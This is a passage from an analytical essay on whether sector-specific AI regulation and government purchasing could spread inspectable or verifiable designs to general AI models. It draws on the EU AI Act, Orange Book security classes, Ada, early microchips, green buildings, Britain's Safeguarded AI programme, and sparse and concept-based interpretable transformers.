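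Non-divisibility means that a company cannot sensibly keep different standards for different customers. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that this condition "does the most analytical work" in her theory. The other four conditions can make a company comply in Europe, but it will comply elsewhere only if splitting its product is harder than changing the product for everyone. In the decision model, this is the comparison between *F* and *pG*.

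Bradford distinguishes three reasons why splitting can fail:

- **Economic.** The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, covers any company that wants to sell there. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply, wherever it sold the products, because separate production would have cost more.
- **Legal.** In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had cleared it, but two companies can't merge in one country and stay apart in another.
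- **Technical.** Google had difficulty isolating the data that it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices globally.

Genetically modified crops are hard to separate by market for both technical and economic reasons. An American farmer who grew EU-approved varieties for Europe and others for home would need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, and pollen would still drift between fields. Some farmers therefore grow only varieties that the EU has approved.

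Other products are easy to sell in different versions. Carmakers fit different technology for different emission rules, and film companies give DVDs regional codes. How much a firm sells in the regulated market can matter more than how easily it can vary its product. An EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars there, but it changed what Japanese and Korean firms made.

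Developers can meet most sector rules for AI by making a separate version of the product, as makers of cars and DVDs do for different markets. The law does not prevent this. The FDA, for example, authorises a product for an intended use and does not regulate the same developer's homework assistant. There is little technical obstacle either. A bank and a student may use the same weights today, but a developer can run a different set for the bank on the same computers. Developers already sell several models of different sizes, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect firms that already separate their products to keep doing so.

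The serious obstacle is economic. Siegmann and Anderljung describe it in terms of forking, the point in development at which a compliant version separates from the ordinary one. Tesla forked late when it limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A chatbot that tells European users they are talking to a machine forks even later, since only the interface differs. If compliance requires new training data or a new training method, the fork comes early, and the company may have to pay for training twice and maintain two systems afterwards.

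The changes most likely to spread are those that a developer must make early and that general customers hardly notice. Removing personal records from the training data is one example, because a developer cannot easily take them out of a finished model. Testing against hostile inputs may be another, if the developer fixes the weaknesses in the model itself and not in a filter. A new architecture is less likely to spread. The developer must adopt it at the very beginning, which raises *F*, but such a deep change is also the most likely to reduce capability, which raises *p*. The developer can also avoid the large *F* by building a small niche model.

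Some requirements cost so little that a large company might apply them everywhere for convenience. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. That cost is a trivial part of *c* for a frontier developer, and adopting the system for every customer would be a paperwork change at depth 4.

### Predictions for the EU's AI Act

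The AI Act was the first large test of these ideas for AI. Before the EU adopted it in 2024, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect for parts of the law. They thought it was particularly likely for medical devices, because companies tend to sell one version worldwide and would have to repeat expensive clinical studies for a second version. They said the same of some tools for managing workers, some legal software and some systems that categorise people by their bodies. They doubted it would happen for credit scoring, since lenders usually work within one country or region and already adapt to local rules.

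They thought the requirements most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They were less sure about the data requirements, because a rule that systems must suit a particular place could push companies to train separate models for Europe.

Their view of general-purpose models was more tentative. They described four ways in which such a model might come to meet the high-risk requirements:

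1. The law might impose duties on its developer directly.
2. Customers who build high-risk products on it might demand compliance by contract.
3. The developer might want the reputation that compliance brings.
4. The developer might enter a high-risk market itself.

The contractual route comes closest to spillover from a sector. For example, a company that uses a language model to summarise job applicants' answers needs details of how the developer trained the model, and might pay extra for them. But if the company can meet the accuracy requirement by fine-tuning the model on its own data or filtering its outputs, the general model doesn't have to change. Siegmann and Anderljung regarded this as an open empirical question. They also noted that a developer can stay out of the sector (the "ignore the niche" row of the table), as OpenAI did when its guidelines for GPT-3 prohibited uses that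 help to decide who is eligible for credit, jobs or housing.

Alex Engler was more cautious in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He also expected regulated products to change worldwide, and compared them to goods on a conveyor belt, where every variation requires another belt and more testing. But he thought foreign companies, governments and standards bodies would help write the detailed rules, so the EU would not set them alone.

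For software that isn't part of a physical product, Engler distinguished platforms from local systems. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so a change for Europe would probably affect everyone. A firm that builds hiring tools for individual employers already makes many separate models, and he expected it to follow the AI Act only for its European models. It might keep logs everywhere, since logging is cheap once the firm has written the code, but it might not pay for human oversight where no law requires it.

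The two analyses disagreed about whether a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would change chatbots outside Europe. Engler expected nearly universal disclosure on websites, because adding a line of text is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was only plausible, because showing the line only to Europeans is trivial too. In the model's terms, *p* and *F* are both close to zero, and the result depends on which is smaller. Customers' opinions of a company that discloses in Paris but not in Chicago could decide the outcome.

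Most of these predictions are about rules spreading between countries, not between sectors. A manufacturer that sells a heart monitor meeting European rules in Brazil has not changed anything it sells outside medicine. Even a strong Brussels effect for medical AI would therefore be weak evidence for the strong claim, which requires a change to pass from the medical product into the general one. LinkedIn comes closer, because recruiters and people who only want to read the news use the same platform, but its algorithms are not a frontier model.

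### What has happened since

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the political scientist Ben Crum judged that it was still too early to say whether the EU AI Act was setting a global standard. According to Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Parliament and Council then agreed in May 2026 on targeted changes that kept the Act's risk-based structure. The changes came into force in July and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Those duties matter most here, and although companies may be preparing for them, nobody can yet observe how companies behave under them.

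The most encouraging evidence for a Brussels effect comes from *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. This shows that foreign firms pay attention to the law, but not that they changed a product, let alone one they sell outside Europe. The article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services, which is the two-line strategy.

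Governments have copied the EU AI Act less than its supporters hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, names Peru as the exception and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* notes that South Korea's law and Japan's bill left out the stricter kinds of requirements. ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* takes a milder view, describing the effect as evolving while countries such as India, Brazil and Japan develop their own rules.

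Wider copying of the rule would increase *R* and give developers more reason to serve the regulated market. They would have a reason to serve it with the same product everyone else gets only if the copies also made separate versions more expensive or wrappers less acceptable.

Crum's reading of the Act is a reason to expect little pressure of this kind. He finds it very procedural and open-ended, and a law that requires procedures leaves developers free to keep their architecture. He also thinks the Act fits a process in which regulators experiment and learn from one another better than it fits Bradford's account of one regulator setting the standard.

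The final Act does impose some duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation and, for the most capable models, safety evaluations. Those duties reach frontier models because legislators targeted those models, not because requirements for hospitals or banks spread to everyone else.

### Learning in a niche

The calculation so far treats the penalty as fixed, but a protected market might shrink it. René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma made the general argument in *Regime Shifts to Sustainability Through Processes of Niche Formation* (1998). New technologies often start out expensive and awkward, and lose to established ones before anybody has learned to improve them. A niche protects them while producers learn what goes wrong, users learn what they want, and suppliers, regulators and investors begin to organise around the technology. Kemp, Schot and Hoogma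 wanted governments to create such niches deliberately and then withdraw the protection in stages.

If a regulated market such as banking bought inspectable models for ten years, engineers would gain tools and experience that they could try on harder problems. The models could also become cheaper to run. Suppose an inspectable design costs twice as much to run as an end-to-end design of the same quality, and each doubling of its total use cuts its cost by 20%. After three doublings, it would cost 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 times as much as it did originally, which is about what the end-to-end design cost at the start.

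The end-to-end model also gets cheaper with use, however. If its use doubles three times over the same period, its cost falls by the same proportion, and the inspectable design is still twice as expensive. The gap closes only if use in the niche doubles more often than use in the general market. This is possible, since a small market can double quickly, but general AI has also been growing fast. Engineers may also learn little about language from working with credit tables, for the same reasons that readable models work so well on tables.

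W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) explains how an early lead can become permanent. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each buyer naturally prefers one, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

Suppose general buyers prefer the end-to-end design by 10 points, regulated buyers prefer the inspectable one by 10 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a design's appeal. A regulated buyer will then choose the end-to-end design once it is more than 10 adopters ahead. If general and regulated buyers arrive in a ratio of 100 to 15, as in the invented example, this happens after about 15 buyers on average. From then on, everyone buys the end-to-end design, including regulated buyers.

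A rule that barred regulated buyers from switching to the end-to-end design would keep the inspectable design in use. But it wouldn't bring back general buyers, who preferred the end-to-end design from the start and now have even more reason to choose it.

In one of Arthur's historical cases, though, a niche did shape the wider market. The US Navy's early work on nuclear reactors for ships gave light-water reactors a head start over other designs, and they went on to dominate civilian power stations in the United States. But the Navy's work came before the large civilian market existed, whereas end-to-end AI models had hundreds of millions of users before any regulated sector had a readable alternative for language. An inspectable design might have a better chance in a new market, such as household robots, if buyers there had not yet settled on an architecture.

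Research spending adds to the difficulty. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu modelled companies that choose which of two technologies to improve. A larger market attracts research because an improvement can earn money from more sales. Scarcity pulls research toward the smaller market, because buyers pay more for whatever is in short supply. Research tends to go to the larger market when buyers can easily replace one product with the other.

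If research followed the hypothetical market sizes, about 87% of it would go to end-to-end models. General chatbot users can easily switch to another model, but regulated buyers cannot replace an inspectable model if the law forbids the alternative. They would therefore pay higher prices and attract some research of their own. Most of that research would probably go into better models for their particular tasks, because that is what these buyers pay for.

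Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous applied this reasoning to clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Without intervention, researchers keep improving the dirty technology because it is already more advanced and has the larger market. If the two technologies are good enough substitutes, a temporary combination of taxes and research subsidies can redirect researchers to the clean one, which can then advance without help. If intervention is delayed, the dirty technology extends its lead and the subsidies must last longer.

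The analogy with AI is imperfect, since nobody has shown that an inspectable general model could ever catch up. Even if one could, a regulated niche would be a weak substitute for the subsidies, because its revenue would be proportional to its size and companies would spend that revenue on the niche's own problems. A government that wanted a general inspectable model would probably have to fund the research directly, or buy enough early versions to give developers a reason to do the research themselves.

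## What happened when governments tried to create demand for verifiable computing?

Governments have used both research money and purchasing power to promote technologies that ordinary buyers weren't asking for. The US Defense Department spent about twenty years pressing computer makers to sell systems whose security it could check, but the most demanding designs never left the military market. Its purchases of early microchips, by contrast, helped create a worldwide industry. Four facts about each attempt help explain the difference: what the government demanded, how large a buyer it was, what the design cost other buyers, and what happened in the general market.

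### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s the US military began to share large computers among many users at once, some of whom were not cleared to see everything on the machine. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly ran unclassified cargo and passenger flights but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted staff without clearances to keep using the same computer. An official panel warned that no existing system could protect secrets under those conditions. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the Pentagon first paid contractors to build secure prototypes, then decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria instead, evaluate commercial products against them, and leave ordinary computer makers to build those products.

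The National Security Agency's computer security centre published the criteria in August 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book. The table gives the main classes and the number of evaluations Lipner reports for 1984 to 1998. New versions of the same product count separately.

| Class | What the vendor had to provide | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
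| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on users and data, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | The same rules across the whole system, with a structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | As B3, with a mathematically verified design | 4 |

Early drafts also included a class A2, which would have required vendors to extend the proofs down to the source code. The final version replaced it with a speculative section about the future.

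The rules that begin at B1 work by comparing levels. If *L*(*u*) is the security level at which someone is working and *L*(*f*) is the classification of a file, then

$$\text{read only if } L(u) \ge L(f), \qquad \text{write only if } L(f) \ge L(u)$$

The rule on writing stops a malicious program from copying a secret into a file that people without clearance can open, but it also gets in the way of ordinary work. For example, an officer working at Secret can read an unclassified message asking when a truck will arrive, but the system blocks an unclassified reply because it might contain something secret. To answer, he has to start a new session at the lower level. Lipner cites an experiment by the Naval Research Laboratory in which a system of this kind proved almost unusable for military email. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the guarantee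 that the mathematics was supposed to give.

The officials behind the Orange Book expected commercial customers to want these controls as well. They saw B1 as preparation for vendors who would soon move on to B2 and above. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not require the controls and would not use them. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* attributes the absence of such features from commercial products to high development costs and a small community of users. According to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later government security project, the government market was "far too small to have any real influence" with successful vendors.

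Digital Equipment, one of the largest computer makers of the time, developed a security kernel for its VAX computers and aimed for an A1 rating. A security kernel is a small program that checks every access to data. Digital's version divided one VAX into several virtual machines, each of which could run an ordinary operating system at its own security level, so customers could have kept much of their existing software. But Digital concluded late in the project that the market was too small, and cancelled it in 1990. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

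The least demanding features did much better. In 1987 a federal committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so civilian customers got the same logins, audit records and file permissions, which are all common today. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

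This contrast within one programme is more informative than most comparisons between industries, because the buyer, the evaluators and many of the vendors were the same. Vendors put features that ordinary customers could use or ignore into their standard products, while the redesigned systems remained niche products. Meeting even C2 could involve a trade-off with speed. IBM expected its RACF security software to reach that class but got only C1 in 1984, apparently because RACF did not ensure that a new file contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the system too much. A competing product included it and passed.

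The paperwork lasted longest. Evaluators soon asked for extensive design documents even at C2 and B1, where the written criteria required little, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers didn't use. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s, and 17 countries were running evaluations under it by 2014. By then independent researchers had been finding holes in commercial software for years, and evaluated products had fared no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

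Mandatory controls eventually reached ordinary people in another form. In 2000 the NSA released SELinux, free code that adds such controls to the Linux operating system, and from 2014 Google made new Android phones enforce SELinux fully. The rules limit the damage a compromised app can do, and the phone's owner never notices them. The NSA got this result by giving away code that fitted an existing product, after the purchasing policy had failed and three decades after the Air Force first asked for secure sharing.

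### One language for the Pentagon

In the 1970s, programmers on American defence projects used at least 450 programming languages and dialects, according to an often-repeated Pentagon count. Some of these existed for a single weapon, and each needed its own tools and trained people. The Pentagon held an international competition to find one replacement, and in 1979 a team led by Jean Ichbiah at the French company CII Honeywell Bull won it with a language called Ada.

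Ada's designers wanted programmers to state their intentions in a form that a computer could check. For example, a programmer can declare that an altitude lies between 0 and 60,000 feet. If a faulty calculation produces 70,000, the program raises an error immediately. In C, Ada's main rival, the program would normally carry on with the wrong number. Ada also separates the description of what each module does from the code that does it, so a reviewer can understand a large program without reading all of it.

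From 1984 the Pentagon required new mission-critical software to be written in the Ada programming language, and in 1990 Congress extended the requirement to all defence software where Ada was cost-effective. The Pentagon was one of the world's largest buyers of software in the 1970s, but by the 1990s banks, offices and households were buying far more, and they had no reason to follow a military rule. Project managers could also apply for waivers, and the Pentagon was buying more commercial software, which didn't have to be in Ada.

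For other buyers, the cost of Ada came mostly from the tools, programmers and code needed to use it. Early Ada compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run, were expensive and often slow. The Pentagon let companies use the name Ada only for compilers that passed a large set of tests, which improved quality but raised the price. Universities taught C, which came with the Unix operating system, and a company that chose C had more programmers to hire and more existing code to reuse.

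*Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council report, recommended that the Pentagon keep its Ada requirement for warfighting software and drop it elsewhere. The Pentagon ended the mandate entirely in April 1997. Ada survived mainly in aircraft, railway signalling and air traffic control, where someone has to justify the code line by line, as under DO-178C in aviation. Boeing used Ada for much of the software on the 777. SPARK, a restricted version of the language, lets engineers prove properties of a program mathematically.

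Ada may have been the better product. In 1995, Stephen Zeigler compared C and Ada code written by the same company and found that the Ada code had fewer defects and cost less to develop. He wasn't neutral, since his company sold Ada tools, but the Boehm committee also saw advantages in using Ada for warfighting software. If they were right, a design can be better for ordinary buyers in the long run and still lose, because each buyer also weighs the tools and staff available at the time of purchase and compatibility with what everyone else uses.

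### Microchips for missiles and the Moon

Integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon, were at first expensive and unusual. Two American programmes, NASA's Apollo and the Air Force's Minuteman II missile, bought them in quantity for guidance computers. Engineers chose them to make the computers small, light and very reliable, not to produce a design that people could read or verify.

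At first, the government was the only real customer. The American figures come from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), and the last column here is total sales minus the government's share.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Average price | Government's share | Sales to everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 1 |
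| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 197 |

The government's share fell by almost two-thirds even as its spending rose from $4 million to about $115 million, so the chips spread because other customers arrived, not because the military left. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 circuits sold in 1962 and 134 million in 1968, or nearly eleven doublings. The price fell by about a quarter with each doubling, slightly faster than the 20% in the earlier example of an inspectable design that becomes cheaper with use.

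Early chips were too expensive for buyers other than the military, but those buyers also wanted the smaller, more reliable circuits the military was paying for. Such circuits are useful in hearing aids and televisions as well as in missiles, so ordinary customers gave up nothing by choosing them once the price fell.

Government demand probably sped up the rise of the integrated circuit but was not the only cause. Fairchild and Texas Instruments had invented their circuits largely with their own money, and in 1964 Fairchild, under no government requirement, cut prices below its costs to attract commercial buyers, betting on future volume. The Army also paid RCA to develop stackable "micromodules", and the Air Force funded a Westinghouse project called molecular electronics, but neither found a lasting civilian market, despite having the same kind of buyer as the integrated circuit.

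This case also differs from AI because, as with the Navy's reactors, the purchases came before a commercial market existed, whereas language models already have one.

### Green buildings in California

The best-designed study of spillover from government buying is about green buildings. In the 2000s some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction, or a similar standard, but did not require this of private developers. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014) examines whether private developers in those cities also began to use LEED more.

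Cities that adopt green building policies may already have developers who favor green buildings, so Simcoe and Toffel matched cities that had adopted a policy with similar cities that had not, and followed both groups over time. They also used instrumental variables, which rely on outside influences on policy adoption to separate the policy's effect from that of local tastes. They found that after the policies, private developers registered more buildings under LEED than would be expected from the comparison cities. More local professionals, such as architects, also obtained LEED accreditation.

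That second finding suggests how the effect spread. Developers won't order green buildings if no local architect knows how to design them, so architects have no demand that would lead them to take the exam. A city that orders a library built to the standard gives architects a reason to learn, and they can then use the same skill on private office blocks. The city doesn't need to be a large buyer to have this effect. However, LEED dated only from 2000, and so few buildings were certified that a handful of new projects could make a large proportional difference.

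LEED also added little to other buyers' costs. In a 2003 report for a Californian state task force, Greg Kats estimated that 33 green buildings cost just under 2% more to build. He expected savings on energy and other costs to repay this many times over, though he was writing for officials who already favoured such buildings. Piet Eichholtz, Nils Kok and John Quigley (2010) found that tenants paid about 3% more per square foot for offices with a green label, but the result was statistically reliable only for the government's Energy Star label, not for LEED.

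The standard was flexible, too. Builders earn points towards LEED from a long menu, so one can install efficient lighting and another can add bicycle storage, depending on what is cheapest at each site. AI developers have no such menu for making an architecture inspectable. Nobody has shown that a frontier model made 40% readable, by picking the easy parts, would be worth anything to a regulated buyer.

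### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has made the most direct attempt to create demand for verifiable AI. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that keeps an AI agent within limits that somebody has specified and checked.

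Suppose the agent helps to balance an electricity grid. The workflow would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers and a frontier model together write a mathematical model of the grid, which people audit. They add a safety specification, for example that the chance of the frequency leaving the range of 49.5 to 50.5 hertz within the next hour must stay below one in a million.
2. Developers adapt a frontier model, perhaps by shrinking it, into a controller that is easier to verify.
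3. Another version of the frontier model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof.
4. In operation, a more cautious backup controller takes over whenever the safety check fails.

People read the specification and the model of the grid, but nobody has to understand the controller's weights. The gatekeeper is a wrapper (depth 3) around a specialised product (depth 2), so the programme could have succeeded completely without changing the architecture of a frontier model.

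Dalrymple set out to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that training an AI system to satisfy such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that even if it worked, "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". The third claim goes further than the two-tier argument, because it denies that even niche customers would buy such a system. He planned to respond with a working system in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

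ARIA was a small sponsor and hardly a buyer. Its £59 million, spread over several years, is less than 1% of the annual AI revenue rate that Microsoft reported in January 2025. Dalrymple was relying on a successful demonstration rather than purchasing power. He hoped it would create a scientific consensus that would make an international agreement possible.

Dalrymple needed the major powers to agree because his plan accepted enormous losses for other users. On his assumptions, it could work if gatekept systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during a transition of less than 15 years. In the earlier decision model, a developer would give up only a few percent of its general profit, so none would volunteer to give up most of it. Dalrymple hoped each major power would accept the restriction if the others did, once the safe route looked short and profitable enough. He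 put the prevailing view at 30 years of research and 3% of the value, and thought a successful programme would move it to 13 years and 6%. These numbers are assumptions in a simple game-theoretic model, and the argument depends heavily on a small change in perceived value.

In November 2025, before anyone could test the plan, ARIA abandoned an £18 million award, almost a third of the budget, that would have paid a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably appear by default. A dedicated team had therefore come to seem much less valuable, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

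ARIA then dropped the second phase of its funding for cyber-physical applications (systems such as power grids in which software controls physical equipment). According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. The first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, including one in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains.

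Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She confirms that the £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore wants to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where attackers already use AI and proofs about software have worked before. She cites a US defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

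The new focus also reflects a change in how much work proofs take. In its £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Benchmark tasks are much simpler than an operating system, so these rates are a poor guide to how much less work the next seL4 will take, but they make a reduction likely. ARIA plans to fund three to six teams to build verified security software, and a separate team will try to break it in every eight-week cycle. According to a later edition of the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, applications have been open on a rolling basis since September 2026.

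The change of plan is weak evidence about whether regulated buyers want verifiable AI. ARIA never offered a finished gatekeeper to a grid operator or a hospital, so no buyer had the chance to refuse one. Nor did ARIA find that the mathematics fails, and it moved more money into that work. The change does count against the hope that a demonstration in a niche would lead to a general rule. People who had helped design that route, and had every reason to believe in it, concluded within two years that it was too slow for the pace of frontier AI and that agreement was becoming less likely. Ammann gives no evidence for her view of international politics, so it is only an informed judgement.

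ARIA now wants general models to produce verifiable software while the models themselves stay opaque. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so it doesn't matter how the model found it. This could create a large market for verified code without any demand for readable AI. Dalrymple thinks frontier developers might train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because they want hard training tasks and a proof is harder to fake than a program that only has to pass tests. That would make the models better at proving things, which their developers already want, but no easier to inspect.

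### Did the product have to be better for everyone?

The comparison below leaves out the AI programme because it has no adoption to measure yet. The Orange Book appears twice because its lower and higher classes had different outcomes.

| Case | Size of the government's demand | Burden on ordinary buyers | General market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, C2 | Small part of the computer market | Low, with features that many could use | Standard features |
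| Orange Book, B2 and above | Smaller still | High, since the rules obstructed everyday work | Almost none |
| Ada | Large in the 1970s, small by the 1990s | High at first, in tools and staff | Survived in safety-critical niches |
| Integrated circuits | All sales in 1962, 37% in 1968 | High at first, then negative as prices fell | Worldwide |
| Green buildings | Each city's own new buildings | About 2% of construction cost, perhaps recovered | More private adoption |

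Demand spread to ordinary buyers when the product was also cheaper or better for them, or cost them so little that they didn't mind. The size of the government buyer explains the pattern less well, because cities buy only a small share of buildings and their policies still had an effect. If this is right, a regulated market will change the general chatbot only when the inspectable version works about as well for ordinary users, such as a student doing homework, as the one it replaces.

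Five cases can't establish a rule like that, however, especially when they are well known, because people remember policies that succeeded or failed conspicuously. A fair test would also include burdensome designs that spread anyway, and products that were better for everyone and had a government buyer but still failed to spread. Ada may be one of those products. Only the green-building study has a comparison group. The others are histories, and Lipner took part in the events he describes.

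Hindsight also makes it easy to judge which technologies were "better for ordinary buyers." In 1962, when chips cost $50 each, a sensible observer could have put integrated circuits in the same category as the VAX security kernel. The difference was how fast chip prices would fall, which nobody could have predicted from government orders. The same uncertainty applies to any inspectable AI design that looks hopelessly expensive now.

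The cases also differ in ways other than cost, and there are too few of them to tell which differences mattered. The chip buyers specified results such as weight and reliability and let engineers choose the design, whereas the Orange Book and Ada prescribed much of the design. The chip purchases came before there was a civilian market, while Ada arrived when other languages already had one. The strongest evidence for the role of cost is the split within the Orange Book, because the buyer and the period were the same, but C2 was also closer to what vendors already sold.

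The Pentagon had a legal mandate for Ada, a purchasing rule for secure systems, and years of research funding, but it could not get the general market to accept a design that made ordinary work harder or more expensive. The cases support, with some confidence, the narrower conclusion that a sector regulator with a smaller budget and no mandate over the general product is unlikely to do better through demand alone.

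## Is there an inspectable design that could serve as a general model?

Nobody has yet shown that an inspectable model can match frontier models on general tasks. Of the three main candidates for language models, the most fully inspectable needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability. The other two need less computing, but much less of how they work can be inspected. Regulated buyers can already get software that checks a chatbot's answers against written rules, so they have less reason to wait for an inspectable chatbot.

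All three candidates modify the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict missing ones. Ordinary transformers are hard to interpret because they represent more concepts than they have neurons. Amodei recalls that most of the individual neurons Anthropic's researchers examined mixed many unrelated words and ideas.

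### Setting most weights to zero

One remedy is to give each neuron very few connections, so that it has less room to mix concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and they gradually tighten the limit on nonzero weights until the sparsest models keep only about one weight in a thousand.

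The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

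The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, the network finds the position where the first neuron responded and copies the second neuron's value from there.

Reading a circuit can also expose a flaw. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. As an invented example, suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.1. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. In 100 tokens they average 0.02, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues used the real circuit to predict that long lists would cause this mistake, and the prediction was correct. Long lists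 also caused it in dense models of similar ability.

An answer that costs one cent to compute with a dense chatbot would cost $1 to $10 with an equally good sparse model. Better software could narrow this gap, but much of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that could skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think that even chips designed for sparse models could not catch up, because they would need extra space to route every weight individually. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way and hope instead to build research models as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

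*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) describe software that lets ordinary graphics processors benefit from zeros in a model's feedforward layers, which hold most of its weights. They report that these layers can be over 99% sparse with a negligible loss of performance. But they use sparsity for speed, while Gao and colleagues impose zeros on the whole network to make it readable, so a fast sparse model might still be as opaque as a dense one.

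Scale remains the main obstacle. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read than smaller ones, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still describes keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult. Frontier models probably have thousands of times as many nonzero weights.

### A layer of named concepts

A less demanding approach leaves most of the transformer unchanged and makes only its last step readable. According to *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February release announcement from the start-up Guide Labs, users can trace any token the model produces to the input, to concepts that people understand and to training data. With 8 billion parameters, it is by far the largest model described here.

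Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design. An ordinary language model turns its internal state directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first breaks that state down into about 33,000 named concepts, a much larger set of unnamed ones that it learns by itself, and a remainder. To teach it the named concepts, the company used software to label over a trillion tokens of text. The score of a token *y* is then an exact sum:

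$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here *k* and *u* measure how active each named and unnamed concept is, *K* and *U* are the directions that represent those concepts in the model, *W* is the token's direction, and ε is the remainder.

Suppose a model like this is writing to a loan applicant and is about to choose the word "late". The named concept "missed payments" might add 1.8 to the word's score, "household budgets" 0.2, the unnamed concepts 0.7 and the remainder 0.3, for a total of 3.0. An operator who wants the letter to avoid the subject can turn "missed payments" down without retraining the model.

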